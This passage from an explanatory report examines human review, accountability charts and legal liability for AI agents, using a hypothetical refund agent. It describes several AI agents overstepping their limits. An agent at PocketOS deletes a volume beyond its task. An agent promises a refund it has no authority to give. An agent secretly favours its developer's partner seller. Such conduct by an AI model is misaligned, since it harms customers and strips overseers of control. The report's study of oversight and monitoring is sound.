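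Sometimes the manufacturer takes most of the blame, as it did after software errors in the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Elish suggests this was partly because the accidents came to light slowly, after months of inquiry. Operators are more likely to become moral crumple zones straight after a well-publicised accident, when they are the most visible people involved. A retailer that waits for an investigation before naming anyone is therefore less likely to blame the wrong person.

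### Who answers if nobody reviews?

The usual argument for keeping reviewers, even if they miss most dangerous commands and then take unfair blame for them, is that removing them could leave nobody answerable, since neither a classifier nor the agent can answer for its mistakes. Elish agrees that this makes it reasonable to hold humans accountable, but adds that "human error" generally means the operator's error, not the designer's.

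The reply is a good reason to hold someone accountable, but a poor reason for that person to be the reviewer. A manager deciding whether to let a classifier handle approvals can meet the conditions much more easily than someone clicking through prompts, because the manager has days to decide, can read the published error rates and test the system, and can say no. If the manager adopts a classifier knowing that it misses about one dangerous command in ten, they have accepted that risk in a way the testers did not.

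This works only if somebody makes the decision. When a developer turns on automatic approval by default, a customer may start using it without considering the error rate. The developer has then made the choice, at least until someone at the customer's company reviews it. Automatic approval also removes the reviewer, the one person who might notice something the policy doesn't cover. Human review is still worthwhile where the stakes justify giving the reviewer enough time and information to do it properly.

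Who makes the final decision also matters. In one version of Yan's experiment, a model allowed eight of the actions and referred ten to the participant, including all seven that went beyond the user's request. Participants then approved those seven 46% of the time. The model's warnings about them took the form of ordinary requests for approval.

### Fewer and larger decisions

An obvious remedy for reviewer fatigue is to ask for approval less often. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) contrasts a reviewer who gets five requests with one who gets 300 and approves a malicious action among them. The more cautious system, which sends 300 requests, has the worse result. This result comes from a model that assumes reviewers tire, and the researchers didn't test it on people.

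Yan's results suggest that sending people fewer approval requests isn't enough to make them block unrequested actions. One group of participants set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. This cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but the group blocked only about 40% of the unrequested actions, compared with 60% for those who decided on each action separately. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions for later. They usually said yes when prompted, and 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead had a person's explicit approval.

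The groups in this comparison weren't fully random, because Yan assigned the later recruits only to the rules group, and 18 actions may be too few to cause much fatigue. Still, participants in every group reported feeling about equally in control, so a retailer can't tell whether its approval system works by asking reviewers how in control they feel.

Asking people to approve larger units of work looks more promising. The 39% rejection rate for plans suggests that people engage with them more than with single commands, but it doesn't show that they catch more dangers, since users may reject a plan simply because they prefer another approach. Mitchell and colleagues also cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. At PocketOS, a plan for the staging task would probably not have mentioned deleting a volume, because the agent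 turned to deletion only after it hit the credential mismatch. Approval of a plan should therefore cover only the steps in it, and the agent should ask again before taking any other consequential action.

The retailer could also group related decisions for review. A reviewer who sees ten camera refunds together may notice that the agent keeps misreading the same phrase, which is hard to spot when the requests arrive separately over a week. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this kind of batch review but don't test it. Batch review suits refunds, which can wait a few hours, better than urgent actions.

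### Written reasons

For high-risk actions, IMDA suggests requiring a person to write a justification before approving or rejecting. A reviewer who must write something like "the customer confirmed camera A by phone" has to have a reason, and that written reason is more useful to an investigator than a record of a click.

A requirement to give written reasons has to cover approvals as well as refusals, or approving becomes the easier option. Sterz and colleagues warn that people who must file a report after overriding a system may stop overriding it, even when they think it is wrong. Written reasons can also become a formality, and there is little direct evidence that they improve the review of agents' actions.

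A related method is to have reviewers decide before they see the agent's recommendation. Sterz and colleagues report that making people think about a case first seems to reduce the influence of the machine's answer, though people like systems that require this less. The refund reviewer could read the customer's message and the order, choose an action, and then learn that the agent was 90% sure of camera A. This takes longer, so it makes most sense for expensive or unusual refunds.

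### Measuring the reviewers

IMDA recommends tracking how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions and how long reviewers take to respond. It treats a low override rate as a possible sign of rubber-stamping, and very short response times as a possible sign of automation bias or fatigue. It also suggests looking for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from their peers'.

A low override rate is ambiguous because it depends on the agent as well as the reviewer. In each of these cases, a reviewer handles 1,000 refund requests and rejects 30, an override rate of 3%.

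| Mistakes by the agent | What the reviewer rejects | Mistakes that get through |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | All 30 mistakes | 0 |
| 100 | 30 of the mistakes | 70 |
| 100 | 30 requests at random, including about 3 mistakes | About 97 |

The perfect first reviewer and the useless third reviewer have the same override rate. A falling rate is just as hard to interpret, since the agent may have improved or the reviewer may have stopped checking. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approvals can reflect habit or time pressure. Software that learns from past approvals which requests to skip could therefore permanently stop asking about actions that a reviewer approved only because they were tired.

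Response times have a similar problem, because an expert may settle an easy case in five seconds. Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking whether review time rises with the complexity of the request. If a reviewer spends as long on a simple return as on an order with two cameras and a final sale, they probably aren't reading either closely.

Planted test cases give a clearer answer because the retailer knows the right decision in advance. Anthropic's experiment used this kind of test, and a retailer could run its own by adding an occasional wrong refund to the queue, as long as its software never pays one out. With one planted case per working day, a reviewer would see about 20 in a month. If they caught 10, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 73%, which is too wide a range to show whether they catch the half needed to justify a $12 review. If ten reviewers together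 caught 100 of 200, the range for the group would narrow to about 43% to 57%. The method is therefore better for judging the approval process than for ranking individual reviewers.

Mitchell and colleagues propose giving people who miss cases a break, a different task or retraining. They warn that such monitoring is also workplace surveillance, and that people may start working to score well on the measure. A reviewer who rejected every request would catch every planted mistake, so the retailer would also have to count how many customers the reviewer wrongly turned away.

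## How should an organisation assign the roles?

Somebody at the retailer has to plant the test cases, read the results and decide whether the reviews are worth doing. Somebody also has to set the agent's threshold and take away its access if it goes wrong. Organisations often assign jobs like these with a RACI chart, which lists activities in rows and people or teams in columns.

### One accountable person per activity

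Temple University's *What RACI Stands For* (2025) defines the four letters roughly as follows:

- Responsible: does the work
- Accountable: owns the outcome and makes the final decisions
- Consulted: gives advice, in a two-way exchange
- Informed: hears about progress or results

Several people can be Responsible for an activity, but exactly one is Accountable. If there were two, each could assume that the other had dealt with a problem. NSW Government's *RACI Matrix* (2021) has the same rule and lets one person hold both roles. It describes the Accountable person as the last to review work before it is complete. No manager can review every decision by an agent that handles 2,000 refunds a day, so the Accountable person has to own how the agent makes those decisions instead.

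Most advice on using RACI charts for agents comes from consultancies and software vendors, and it is untested. Nobody seems to have compared organisations that have such a chart with those that don't. The case for any particular chart therefore depends on the reasons for each role it assigns.

### Can an agent be Responsible?

The advisers disagree about what role to give the agent itself. Temple University's template gives it its own column beside the human staff. McDaniel (2026), writing for the consultancy Gartner, assigns roles in a real case. The *Financial Times* had reported that Kiro, an AI coding agent, caused a 13-hour outage at Amazon Web Services in December 2025. Amazon disputed the report and blamed the people who had allowed Kiro's code into live use. McDaniel considers Kiro Responsible for the coding error and those people Accountable.

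Profit.co, a software vendor, objects that every role in a RACI chart assumes a named person. An agent has no authority and can't answer for anything, so a chart that marks it Responsible or Accountable only looks clear. By contrast, Neam's *Chapter 21 — RACI*, part of the documentation for a system of cooperating agents, always makes the coordinating agent Accountable, on the grounds that only this agent has the full context. But an agent that knows the most about a refund still can't answer for it.

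The dispute about "Responsible" is partly about what the word means. In the chart it only means doing the work, and the refund agent does some of it. But people also expect a colleague to explain mistakes and learn from them. A manager can ask a clerk why they misread "the second one" and expect them to remember the answer next time. The agent's explanation may be unreliable, and somebody else has to change its instructions or its model. If the agent is the only one marked Responsible in a row, that row therefore includes nobody who can correct the work. The retailer can mark the agent Responsible for deciding routine refunds as long as it also marks a person who maintains the agent, which RACI allows.

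### Classes of action

Suppose the retailer's chart for its refund agent project makes the head of customer service accountable for "the refund agent". A customer then asks the agent to pay $180 into an account that doesn't match the order. The head of customer service approved the project but never considered this kind of payment, so they haven't accepted its risk, even though they are named on the chart. The fraud team assumes that customer service has considered it.

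Agentic AI Wiki's *Accountability & Ownership*, an anonymous guide, recommends assigning the four roles for each class of action an agent takes, as well as for the project, so that anyone can work out which human was accountable for an action. This seems right, because different classes carry different risks. A wrong refund to the customer's own card usually loses the price of the item, while a payment to a stranger's account may be fraud. Dayos's tiers for IT requests similarly separate classes of action, but they determine how much the agent may do rather than who is accountable for it.

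Too many classes would make the chart unusable. The retailer could start with the classes its fixed rules already use, such as refunds above and below $500, and split a class only when different people should own the risks within it.

### A matrix for the refund agent

The matrix below covers refunds of up to $500 to the account that paid for the order. The process owner is the refunds manager, the vendor supplies the agent, and an A in a team's column means the team's named lead.

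| Activity | Process owner | Product team | Security team | Reviewer | Vendor | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the cost ratio | A, R | C | – | C | – | – |
| Granting permissions | C | R | A | I | C | – |
| Measuring calibration | I | A, R | – | R | C | – |
| Answering escalations | A | I | – | R | – | C |
| Accepting residual risk | A, R | C | C | I | – | – |
| Reviewing incidents | C | R | A | C | C | – |

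The refunds manager sets the cost ratio because the losses come out of that manager's budget and the complaints go to that manager. The product team can turn the ratio into a threshold but has no special standing to choose the ratio. Reviewers can tell the manager how long a check takes.

The security lead should control the agent's permissions. The refunds manager has a reason to ask for broad access, because they want refunds to go through quickly, and may not know what a given token allows, just as Crane didn't. But the security lead has no authority to spend the refund budget, and IMDA's rule is that nobody should give an agent more power than they have. So the manager has to specify what the agent may pay, and the security lead may reduce that access but not add to it.

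Accountability for measuring calibration is the most debatable assignment. The product team has the logs and can correct the agent's confidence, but it also benefits when the agent looks good. The refunds manager would have less reason to favour the agent but probably couldn't run the audit. As a compromise, the product lead could own the measurement while reviewers judge a random sample of refunds without seeing the agent's confidence. The vendor contributes its own test results and should warn of model changes, since an audit of the old model may not hold for the new one.

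The refunds manager decides how many reviewers handle escalations and how long they get for each request. If a reviewer misses the second camera because of a ten-second quota, the manager should be accountable for setting that quota.

The refunds manager also accepts the residual risk, which adds up across refunds. If the agent decides 1,900 refunds a day on its own and gets 98% of them right, it makes 38 mistakes a day. At $240 each, they cost $9,120. A manager with authority to write off $240 may not have authority to accept a daily loss of that size, in which case the A belongs to someone more senior. IMDA advises organisations to decide whether the remaining risk is tolerable, and a person with the authority to accept that risk has to make the decision.

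The security lead runs incident reviews, because the refunds manager set the cost ratio and the reviewers' workload and so might prefer to blame a reviewer. The security lead can also cut off the agent's access during the review. If the incident involves permissions that the security lead granted, somebody outside the matrix, such as an internal auditor, should take over. Investigators should read the agent's logs rather than ask it to explain its actions, because its later account of its reasons is weak evidence.

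The vendor has no A, since the retailer's chart can't bind another company. The retailer has to get what it needs by contract. IMDA suggests terms on security, performance guarantees and data protection. It also suggests features such as narrowly limited access keys and logs of every tool the agent uses. If the vendor won't provide these, IMDA advises considering another product or giving the agent a smaller job. For example, if a vendor refuses to give notice of model changes, the retailer could require human review whenever its own tests detect a change.

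### Is there enough time to review?

Assigning an A for escalations helps little if the reviewers can't keep up. If the agent handles 2,000 cases a day and escalates 5% of them, reviewers receive 100 requests, which take six hours and 40 minutes at four minutes each. One full-time reviewer can just about manage this, with 80 minutes of an eight-hour day left for breaks and training. But the number of requests would exceed 120, or eight hours of work, on about one day in 50 by chance alone. Overloaded days would be more common in practice because difficult cases tend to arrive together, for instance after a sale.

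If the escalation rate doubles to 10%, the reviewer has 800 minutes of work a day and only 400 minutes to do it. If they keep spending four minutes on each request, the backlog grows by 100 requests a day, and after a five-day week a new request waits five working days. If they clear the queue by spending two minutes on each, they will probably catch fewer mistakes, and the retailer will be taking more risk without anybody having decided to.

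The product team should first find out why the rate doubled. A model update may have made the agent less confident without making it less accurate. If an audit shows that the agent gets 97% of the extra 100 cases right, its mistakes on them would cost $720 a day, while reviewing them would cost $1,200 at $12 each. Correcting the agent's confidence would then bring the rate back down.

If the agent really is only 90% likely to be right on these cases, letting it decide them costs $2,400 a day. The retailer can add staff, accept the higher risk, or narrow the agent's task by removing a troublesome group of refunds, such as final sales. A second reviewer saves $1,200 a day compared with letting the agent decide, provided the reviewer's answers are right. Narrowing the task also takes staff time, because people then have to handle those refunds from start to finish.

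This decision belongs to the refunds manager, who is accountable for the cost ratio, escalations and residual risk. If different people held these responsibilities, the one who paid the reviewers could save money by letting the agent take more risk with somebody else's budget. If the manager can't hire anyone, someone who can has to make the decision. Until that person decides, the threshold should stay where it is and the extra requests should wait.

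The accountable person's time is limited too. McDaniel warns that their burden grows with automation because they must answer for more output, produced faster. McKinsey's *Accountability by design in the agentic organization* suggests that one manager with a small team could direct hundreds of agents. If each of 100 agents needed ten minutes of the manager's attention a day, that would take almost 17 hours.

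### How Singapore divides the work

IMDA's framework assigns responsibilities to groups of people within an organisation. It offers the division as an illustration, since organisations differ.

| Group | Main responsibilities |
|---|---|
| Leaders | Set goals, permitted uses, limits on data access, and how risks and escalations are handled |
| Product teams | Design, build, test and monitor agents, and teach people to use them |
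| Security teams | Set basic safeguards, model threats and regularly attack the system to find weaknesses |
| Users | Use agents responsibly, attend training, follow policies and report problems |

This division covers the whole life of an agent, including its design and the training of its users, which the refund matrix leaves out. But it names groups, whereas RACI requires one person, and it doesn't specifically assign the job of deciding what a mistake costs. Leaders could do that as part of their approach to risk, and product teams could measure calibration as part of monitoring. A retailer that copied the table without adding these jobs might have nobody doing them.

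PwC Singapore's arrangement, which IMDA includes as a case study, comes closer to a RACI chart. PwC's three-agent system drafts research and analysis for internal reports. A use case owner is accountable for the system's responsible use and for human oversight, and confirms that the system serves a legitimate need. The Technology Risk Management team advises on risks and controls, such as access rights. The AI Factory, PwC's development team, builds and maintains the system and handles model changes instead of leaving them to users. Subject specialists check and approve each draft before anyone relies on it.

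In RACI terms, the use case owner is Accountable, the risk team is Consulted, and the AI Factory and the specialists are Responsible for different parts of the work. PwC's arrangement also separates the people who build the system from those who advise on its risks, but it is easier to run than the retailer's would be because a specialist reads every draft and can discard a bad one. IMDA's account describes how PwC divides the work but does not cover whether the division reduced errors.

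### Personal accountability in British finance

A RACI chart has only the force that an organisation gives it. In British finance, the Senior Managers Regime gives named individuals legal responsibility for regulated activities and requires them to take reasonable steps to prevent breaches of the rules, as Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA publishes Mills Review into AI* (2026) explains. The regime wouldn't apply to an ordinary retailer, but it shows what a stricter version of the "accountable" role in RACI involves.

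The Accountable person in a RACI chart owns the outcome, whereas the British test is about what the manager did. Aveni, a software vendor, describes reasonable steps as those a sensible person in the role would have taken, with a written record made at the time. According to PA Consulting's *Is agentic AI the greatest test of the SMCR so far*, managers can delegate, but they need effective oversight and evidence that they understand the risks. By this standard, a refunds manager could defend an ordinary $240 mistake if they had set the threshold from audited figures, but not if they had never asked for the figures.

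The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) applies this regime to AI. According to FD Capital's *AI, Accountability and SM&CR for Finance Leaders*, FCA executive director David Geale told Parliament's Treasury Committee that individuals are "on the hook" for harm caused by AI. The same article says the FCA has acknowledged that reasonable steps are hard to define when a model changes every week and contains parts the firm doesn't control.

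The FCA's Mills Review of July 2026 describes five roles for the human as AI takes on more of the work. An operator uses AI as a tool, a collaborator works alongside it, and a consultant decides after receiving its recommendation. An approver authorises actions that the AI has prepared, and an observer watches results while it acts within limits. TLT's *FCA publishes landmark Mills Review into AI and retail financial services* reports that the review expects the regime to cope with the first three roles but sees a potential accountability gap in the last two. The retailer's staff would work almost entirely in those last two, as approvers for the 5% of refunds that the agent escalates and as observers for the rest. Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services* quotes a passage from the review stating that firms and individuals still remain accountable, even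 for model behaviour outside their direct control.

The regime is clearer about who is accountable than about what that person has to do, and managers have been asking for more detail. In January 2026 the Treasury Committee recommended that the FCA publish practical guidance by the end of the year, including on individual accountability, according to Linklaters' *FCA set deadline for giving UK firms more AI guidance*. In October the FCA published examples of good and poor practice in *AI in financial services* (2026). A month later a partner at the law firm BCLP argued in Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) that these examples do little to clarify what the regulator expects. On 24 November the FCA repeated that firms using agents, and their senior managers, keep their regulatory obligations, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026). Older enforcement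 decisions about new IT systems offer some help. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard concludes from them that senior managers must at least consider carefully what a new AI tool is for.

Personal accountability can also make people too cautious. If the refunds manager could lose their job over a bad refund but gained nothing from the savings, they might set the threshold at 99%. If a review costs $12, that threshold makes sense only if a mistake costs $1,200. The retailer can reduce this caution by judging the manager on the quality of the decision and on the total cost of mistakes and reviews, rather than on whether a mistake occurred.

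### Owners in name only

A chart with one accountable role in every row can still fail if several people share that role. If the agent sends its escalations to an inbox shared by four reviewers, each may leave the camera request for a colleague who knows more about final sales, and the customer waits. A rule against paying without approval protects the retailer's money but doesn't get the customer an answer. The software should assign each request to one reviewer and pass it to a named deputy if that reviewer doesn't reply in time. Agentic AI Wiki allows an on-call rota for the accountable role, which works as long as the rota shows who was on duty at any moment and each person hands over their open cases.

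Some owners can't stop the agent themselves. If the refunds manager has to ask the product team to switch it off and the team takes an hour to respond, an agent that handles 2,000 cases in an eight-hour day will decide another 250. If a fault makes one refund in five wrong, the delay costs $12,000. IMDA recommends having a way to take a malfunctioning agent offline. The manager should have a software control that blocks the agent's payments. The retailer should test it before launch and again after major changes, preferably with the manager operating it.

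An owner may also be on holiday or have left the company. A deputy needs the same authority as the owner, including the power to refuse, or they can only forward messages. IMDA advises keeping a central record of every agent and its permissions, and linking each agent to a supervising agent, a human user or a department. For accountability, the retailer should insist on a named person rather than a department or a supervising agent, because the owner must be someone who can be contacted and can accept a risk. When that person leaves, the retailer can use the record to find the agents that need a new owner, and suspend any that don't get one.

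Finally, an owner may learn of a risk, such as a 20% error rate, only after something has gone wrong, when it is too late to refuse it. This can easily happen when a project team fills in the chart without asking the people named in it. Aveni recommends that a senior manager sign off each deployment in writing and list the controls they are relying on. For the refund agent, the document should also state the threshold, the audited error rate, the expected daily loss and the date of the next review. The refunds manager should sign it again whenever the vendor changes the model or the agent gets new permissions.

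## Who is legally liable when an unsure agent acts wrongly?

The refunds manager's signature settles who within the retailer answers for the agent, but it doesn't bind a customer who has lost money. The customer can usually claim against the retailer. The law determines whether the retailer has to pay, and whether it can pass any of the loss on to the companies that supplied the agent.

Suppose that before buying a $240 camera in a clearance sale, a customer asks the agent whether they could return it. Clearance cameras are final sales, and the retailer has never let the agent make exceptions. The agent records 70% confidence that the store accepts such returns. Without checking the policy or asking anyone, it promises a full refund within 30 days. The customer buys the camera, sends it back a week later and asks for the refund.

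### If a clerk had made the promise

When a human clerk makes a promise like this, courts apply long-established rules from agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others. The person who acts is the legal agent, and the person or company they act for is the principal.

A legal agent has actual authority to do what the principal has told them to do and whatever they reasonably understand that to include. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the example of an agent whose principal wants a document sent overnight. The agent may choose the courier, but if the principal sets a $100 limit and the agent spends $150, the agent may have to pay the extra $50. A clerk at the retailer would have no actual authority to promise the refund, because the returns policy rules it out.

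The retailer would probably still have to honour the clerk's promise, because the clerk had apparent authority. Apparent authority depends on what the principal has led an outsider to believe, for example by giving someone a job title or a business card. The retailer put the clerk on its service desk to answer questions about returns, so the customer could reasonably believe the answer. The customer's case would be weaker if the price tag had said "final sale, no returns". Riedl and Desai explain that the rule puts the risk on the principal because the principal controls how the agent appears to outsiders. Without the rule, principals could keep the good bargains their agents made and disown the bad ones, and few people would want to deal with agents.

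A principal can also ratify an act by approving it later. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) describes this as giving authority after the fact. If the refunds manager hears about the promise and tells the customer to send the camera back, the retailer has probably ratified it. But ratification generally requires the principal to know the material facts. A manager who approved a request mentioning only "$240 for a camera" could argue that they never ratified a refund on a final sale.

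### Why software is not a legal agent

American courts often rely on the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a summary of the case law by the American Law Institute. It defines agency as a relationship between two persons who both consent to it. Software is not a person and can't consent. Riedl and Desai add that the law controls human agents' behavior partly through financial and criminal penalties, which software can't face. The Restatement instead treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it.

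Even if the agent is an instrument, the retailer is still bound by its promise. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every American state has adopted, an automated system can form a contract even when nobody reviewed the terms. A customer can also sue for negligence (a failure to take reasonable care), misrepresentation, or a defective product. A court can rule on these claims without deciding what kind of being the agent is.

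This much is fairly settled, but legal scholars disagree about how far agency law should still guide courts and developers. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, uses agency law to identify problems but does not propose applying it directly. Some of the duties it places on a legal agent concern uncertainty. The agent must make reasonable efforts to tell the principal material facts, interpret instructions reasonably, and sometimes ask for clarification. A clerk who was only 70% sure of the returns policy and kept quiet might breach these duties. But Kolt points out that researchers still can't reliably establish what an AI agent "knows", which makes a duty to disclose it hard to enforce.

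Kolt also warns that simply copying agency law could give companies bad incentives. A principal's liability for a legal agent's wrongs depends on how much the principal controls the agent. If the same rule applied to software, a retailer could reduce its liability by supervising its AI agent less. Kolt would rather divide liability according to each company's ability to prevent the harm and its resources to remedy it.

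The standard of care raises a similar difficulty. The law expects more of legal agents with special skills, so it might expect more of a specialised refund agent than of a general assistant doing the same job. That seems fair, but Kolt worries that the biggest developers would avoid the higher standard by not building specialised agents. Smaller companies with fewer resources might then build them less safely.

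Riedl and Desai are more confident in existing arrangements. They expect courts to draw on agency law when an agent makes a mistake while shopping online, and they think ordinary payment systems will limit the damage. For example, one shopping agent bought a dozen eggs for $31.43, including taxes and fees. The card company can often reverse the payment in such cases. But this protection applies only to purchases, and a card company could not have reversed the deletion at PocketOS.

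Riedl and Desai are more worried about loyalty. Suppose a user asks for an item under $500, and the agent finds it at $425 from one seller and $450 from another. It pays $450 because the company that runs the agent has a deal with that seller. The user got the item within budget and may never learn of the cheaper offer. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty. Riedl and Desai propose that developers train agents to be loyal to their users and to disclose whom they act for.

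Lee (2025), in *AI Agents’ Shadow Principals*, argues that agency law has no adequate tools for dealing with the developer, a "shadow principal" with persistent and largely hidden influence on an agent that supposedly acts for its user. Lee would adapt the law rather than abandon it. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, had already used the phrase more broadly, for platforms and advertisers as well as developers. Lee's argument is awkward for Riedl and Desai, because the developer who would train the agent to be loyal is one of the parties whose influence causes the conflict.

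*AI Agents are not ready* objects more generally that an AI agent has no single principal, since trainers, hosts, application developers and users all shape what it does, and that it can't fulfil the duties of loyalty, disclosure, care and obedience. Stanford Law School avoids part of this problem by suggesting that the company providing the software could be the customer's legal agent, since a company can consent, hold money and defend a lawsuit. Whether the company is one may depend on its terms of service.

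These are arguments about what the law should become. They make little difference to the customer with the camera, who has a claim against the retailer on almost any view. They matter more when the retailer tries to recover its loss from the developer.

### What courts have decided

The closest decided case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of a bill on AI liability, summarises it. Air Canada's chatbot advised Jake Moffatt, who needed to fly to a grandmother's funeral, to book at full fare and apply for the bereavement discount afterwards, but the airline's policy required passengers to apply before the flight. The airline refused the discount, suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and argued that Moffatt could have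 followed a link to the correct policy.

The tribunal rejected both arguments and ordered Air Canada to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including fees. It treated the case as negligent misrepresentation and found that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The tribunal therefore didn't need to apply agency law or consider how confident the chatbot had been.

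The customer who bought the clearance camera because of what the agent wrote could make the same claim. The retailer might argue that a "final sale" notice made it unreasonable to rely on the agent. *Moffatt* isn't binding on other courts, and the sum was small, but its reasoning is ordinary negligence law that they could easily adopt.

On 28 May 2026 the Munich Regional Court granted an interim injunction against Google over its AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) reports that one summary had wrongly described a publishing house as running subscription scams. German law had long protected Google from direct liability for search results, which mostly show other people's words. The court refused that protection here for three reasons, according to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds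 in Munich* (2026): the summaries are in Google's own words, they contained claims found in none of the sources, and the victims would otherwise have had no remedy.

Google had argued that users know AI makes mistakes and can check the sources, according to Tech Newsday's *German court rules Google liable for false statements in AI Overviews* (2026). The court was not persuaded. Canadian Lawyer's *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* reports that the court found the summaries were self-contained statements that didn't mention other interpretations or unreliable content. The court also observed that Google was undermining its own product by calling it so untrustworthy.

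This suggests that a line at the bottom of the chat such as "AI can make mistakes" would give the retailer little protection. Stating a specific doubt could protect it more. If the agent had written "this may be a final sale, so please wait while I check", the customer would have had no promise to rely on. But the Munich ruling is a weak basis for predictions about agents, because it is a lower court's interim decision about false statements. The court ordered Google to stop repeating them, with fines of up to €250,000 per violation, but did not decide on damages.

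### American statutes and regulators

California has ruled out Air Canada's first argument by statute. Since January 2026, *Civil Code section 1714.46* has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from claiming in their defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. The state's Senate Judiciary Committee knew of no defendant who had succeeded with that defence, so the law is mainly preventive.

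The statute doesn't make the retailer automatically liable. The customer still has to prove every part of the claim, and the statute preserves other defences:

| Defence | How the retailer might use it |
|---|---|
| Autonomy | "The agent made the promise on its own." The statute bars this |
| Causation | "The customer had already bought the camera before asking" |
| Foreseeability | "Nobody could have expected the agent to invent a refund" |
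| Comparative fault | "The developer supplied an overconfident model" |

A retailer may not argue in its defence that its agent acted autonomously, but it may still make part of that argument by claiming that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did. This claim is close to Matthias's argument about the responsibility gap. The claim would be hard to make if the agent had recorded a 30% chance of being wrong.

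The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, has also rejected the idea that the agent is an independent culprit. At a Reuters event on 25 September 2026, its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that "If someone tells a tool to do something, and the tool does it", nobody asks what to do about the tool (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*). He added that "audit trails tell the real story". According to Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, he meant that when AI companies had claimed a system escaped human control, the records later showed it following instructions.

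Ferguson's comparison works less well for an unsure agent, which may do something that nobody told it to do. At PocketOS, an audit trail would lead back to whoever created the token and whoever set its permissions, but not to anyone who ordered the deletion. The chairman's remarks also only indicate how he would like to use existing powers, and are not law. *US FTC shouldn't be lead AI enforcer, Chairman Ferguson says* (Hughes, 2026) reports that in April he had told a Senate committee that the FTC shouldn't become the "general all-purpose AI regulator".

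The gap is larger in criminal law. The main American hacking statute requires intentional access, which prosecutors can hardly prove when an agent breaks into a system nobody told it to enter. In *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026), law professor Gabriel Weil warns that agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, and no one would be liable. In Congress, a proposal from Senators Hawley and Murphy would make developers liable for failing to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities. Representative Trahan's draft would make developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care.

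### What the EU requires of human overseers

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties before any harm occurs. The strictest apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education, credit assessment and critical infrastructure. Article 14 requires the provider (roughly, the developer) to design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limitations, stay alert to automation bias, interpret and override its output, and stop the system.

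Article 26 requires a deployer to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. The deployer must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These requirements resemble the conditions for a valid approval, except that Article 26 doesn't mention time for review. A deployer that gave trained reviewers ten seconds per request might still breach it by failing to support them, but that depends on how broadly "support" is interpreted.

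These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them through Regulation 2026/1744, which took effect on 27 July, as the National Law Review reports. They now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026). Deployers of any AI system must already take measures to support their staff's AI literacy.

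An ordinary refund agent isn't on the EU AI Act's high-risk list, though an agent that assessed customers' credit would be. The Act relies on regulators and fines and doesn't give the customer a claim for compensation. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault-based claims over AI easier, but withdrew it in 2025. The customer therefore has to use national law or the EU's new rules on defective products.

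### The new Product Liability Directive

Under the European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024), a manufacturer is liable for harm from a defective product even if it took every care. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect. Software and AI systems now count as products, and *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) compares the position of an AI tool's seller to that of a kettle manufacturer. For as long as the manufacturer controls the software, it can also be liable for faulty updates or for failing to provide security updates.

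The new rules apply to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. The EU corrected this date from 9 December, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). An agent sold earlier generally stays under the old rules, but a substantial modification can bring it under the new ones.

Each member state must also put the directive into national law by 9 December, but many were behind schedule. In late summer Reed Smith counted three countries that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws, seven at an early stage and five with no public progress. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to the governing coalition's press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). On 4 December Januschewsky reported that Austria's government had still not put a bill before parliament. One private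 party normally can't sue another under a directive itself, so a customer in a country that misses the deadline may have to wait for the national law.

The directive covers death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, as well as damage to property and the loss of data. But only individuals can claim, and the directive excludes purely financial losses and data used for professional purposes. This leaves out many of the mistakes that business agents make:

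| Mistake | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| The agent promises a refund that the retailer won't pay | No, the loss is purely financial |
| The agent deletes a company's booking database, as at PocketOS | No, the claimant is a company and the data is professional |
| A personal assistant deletes its user's family photos | Yes, if a defect in the assistant caused the loss |

Customers whose losses fall outside the directive can still use national contract or negligence law, which it leaves in place.

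The directive makes the claims it covers easier to prove. A court can order a company to disclose evidence in an understandable form. If technical complexity makes a defect or its effect excessively difficult to prove, the court can presume it. National laws may differ on some points. Most countries let a manufacturer escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. According to Reed Smith, Germany will mostly keep this defence, while Finland will continue to exclude it. Finland and Sweden have also drafted less demanding tests for the presumptions, and these tests may conflict with the directive.

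### How the companies share the loss

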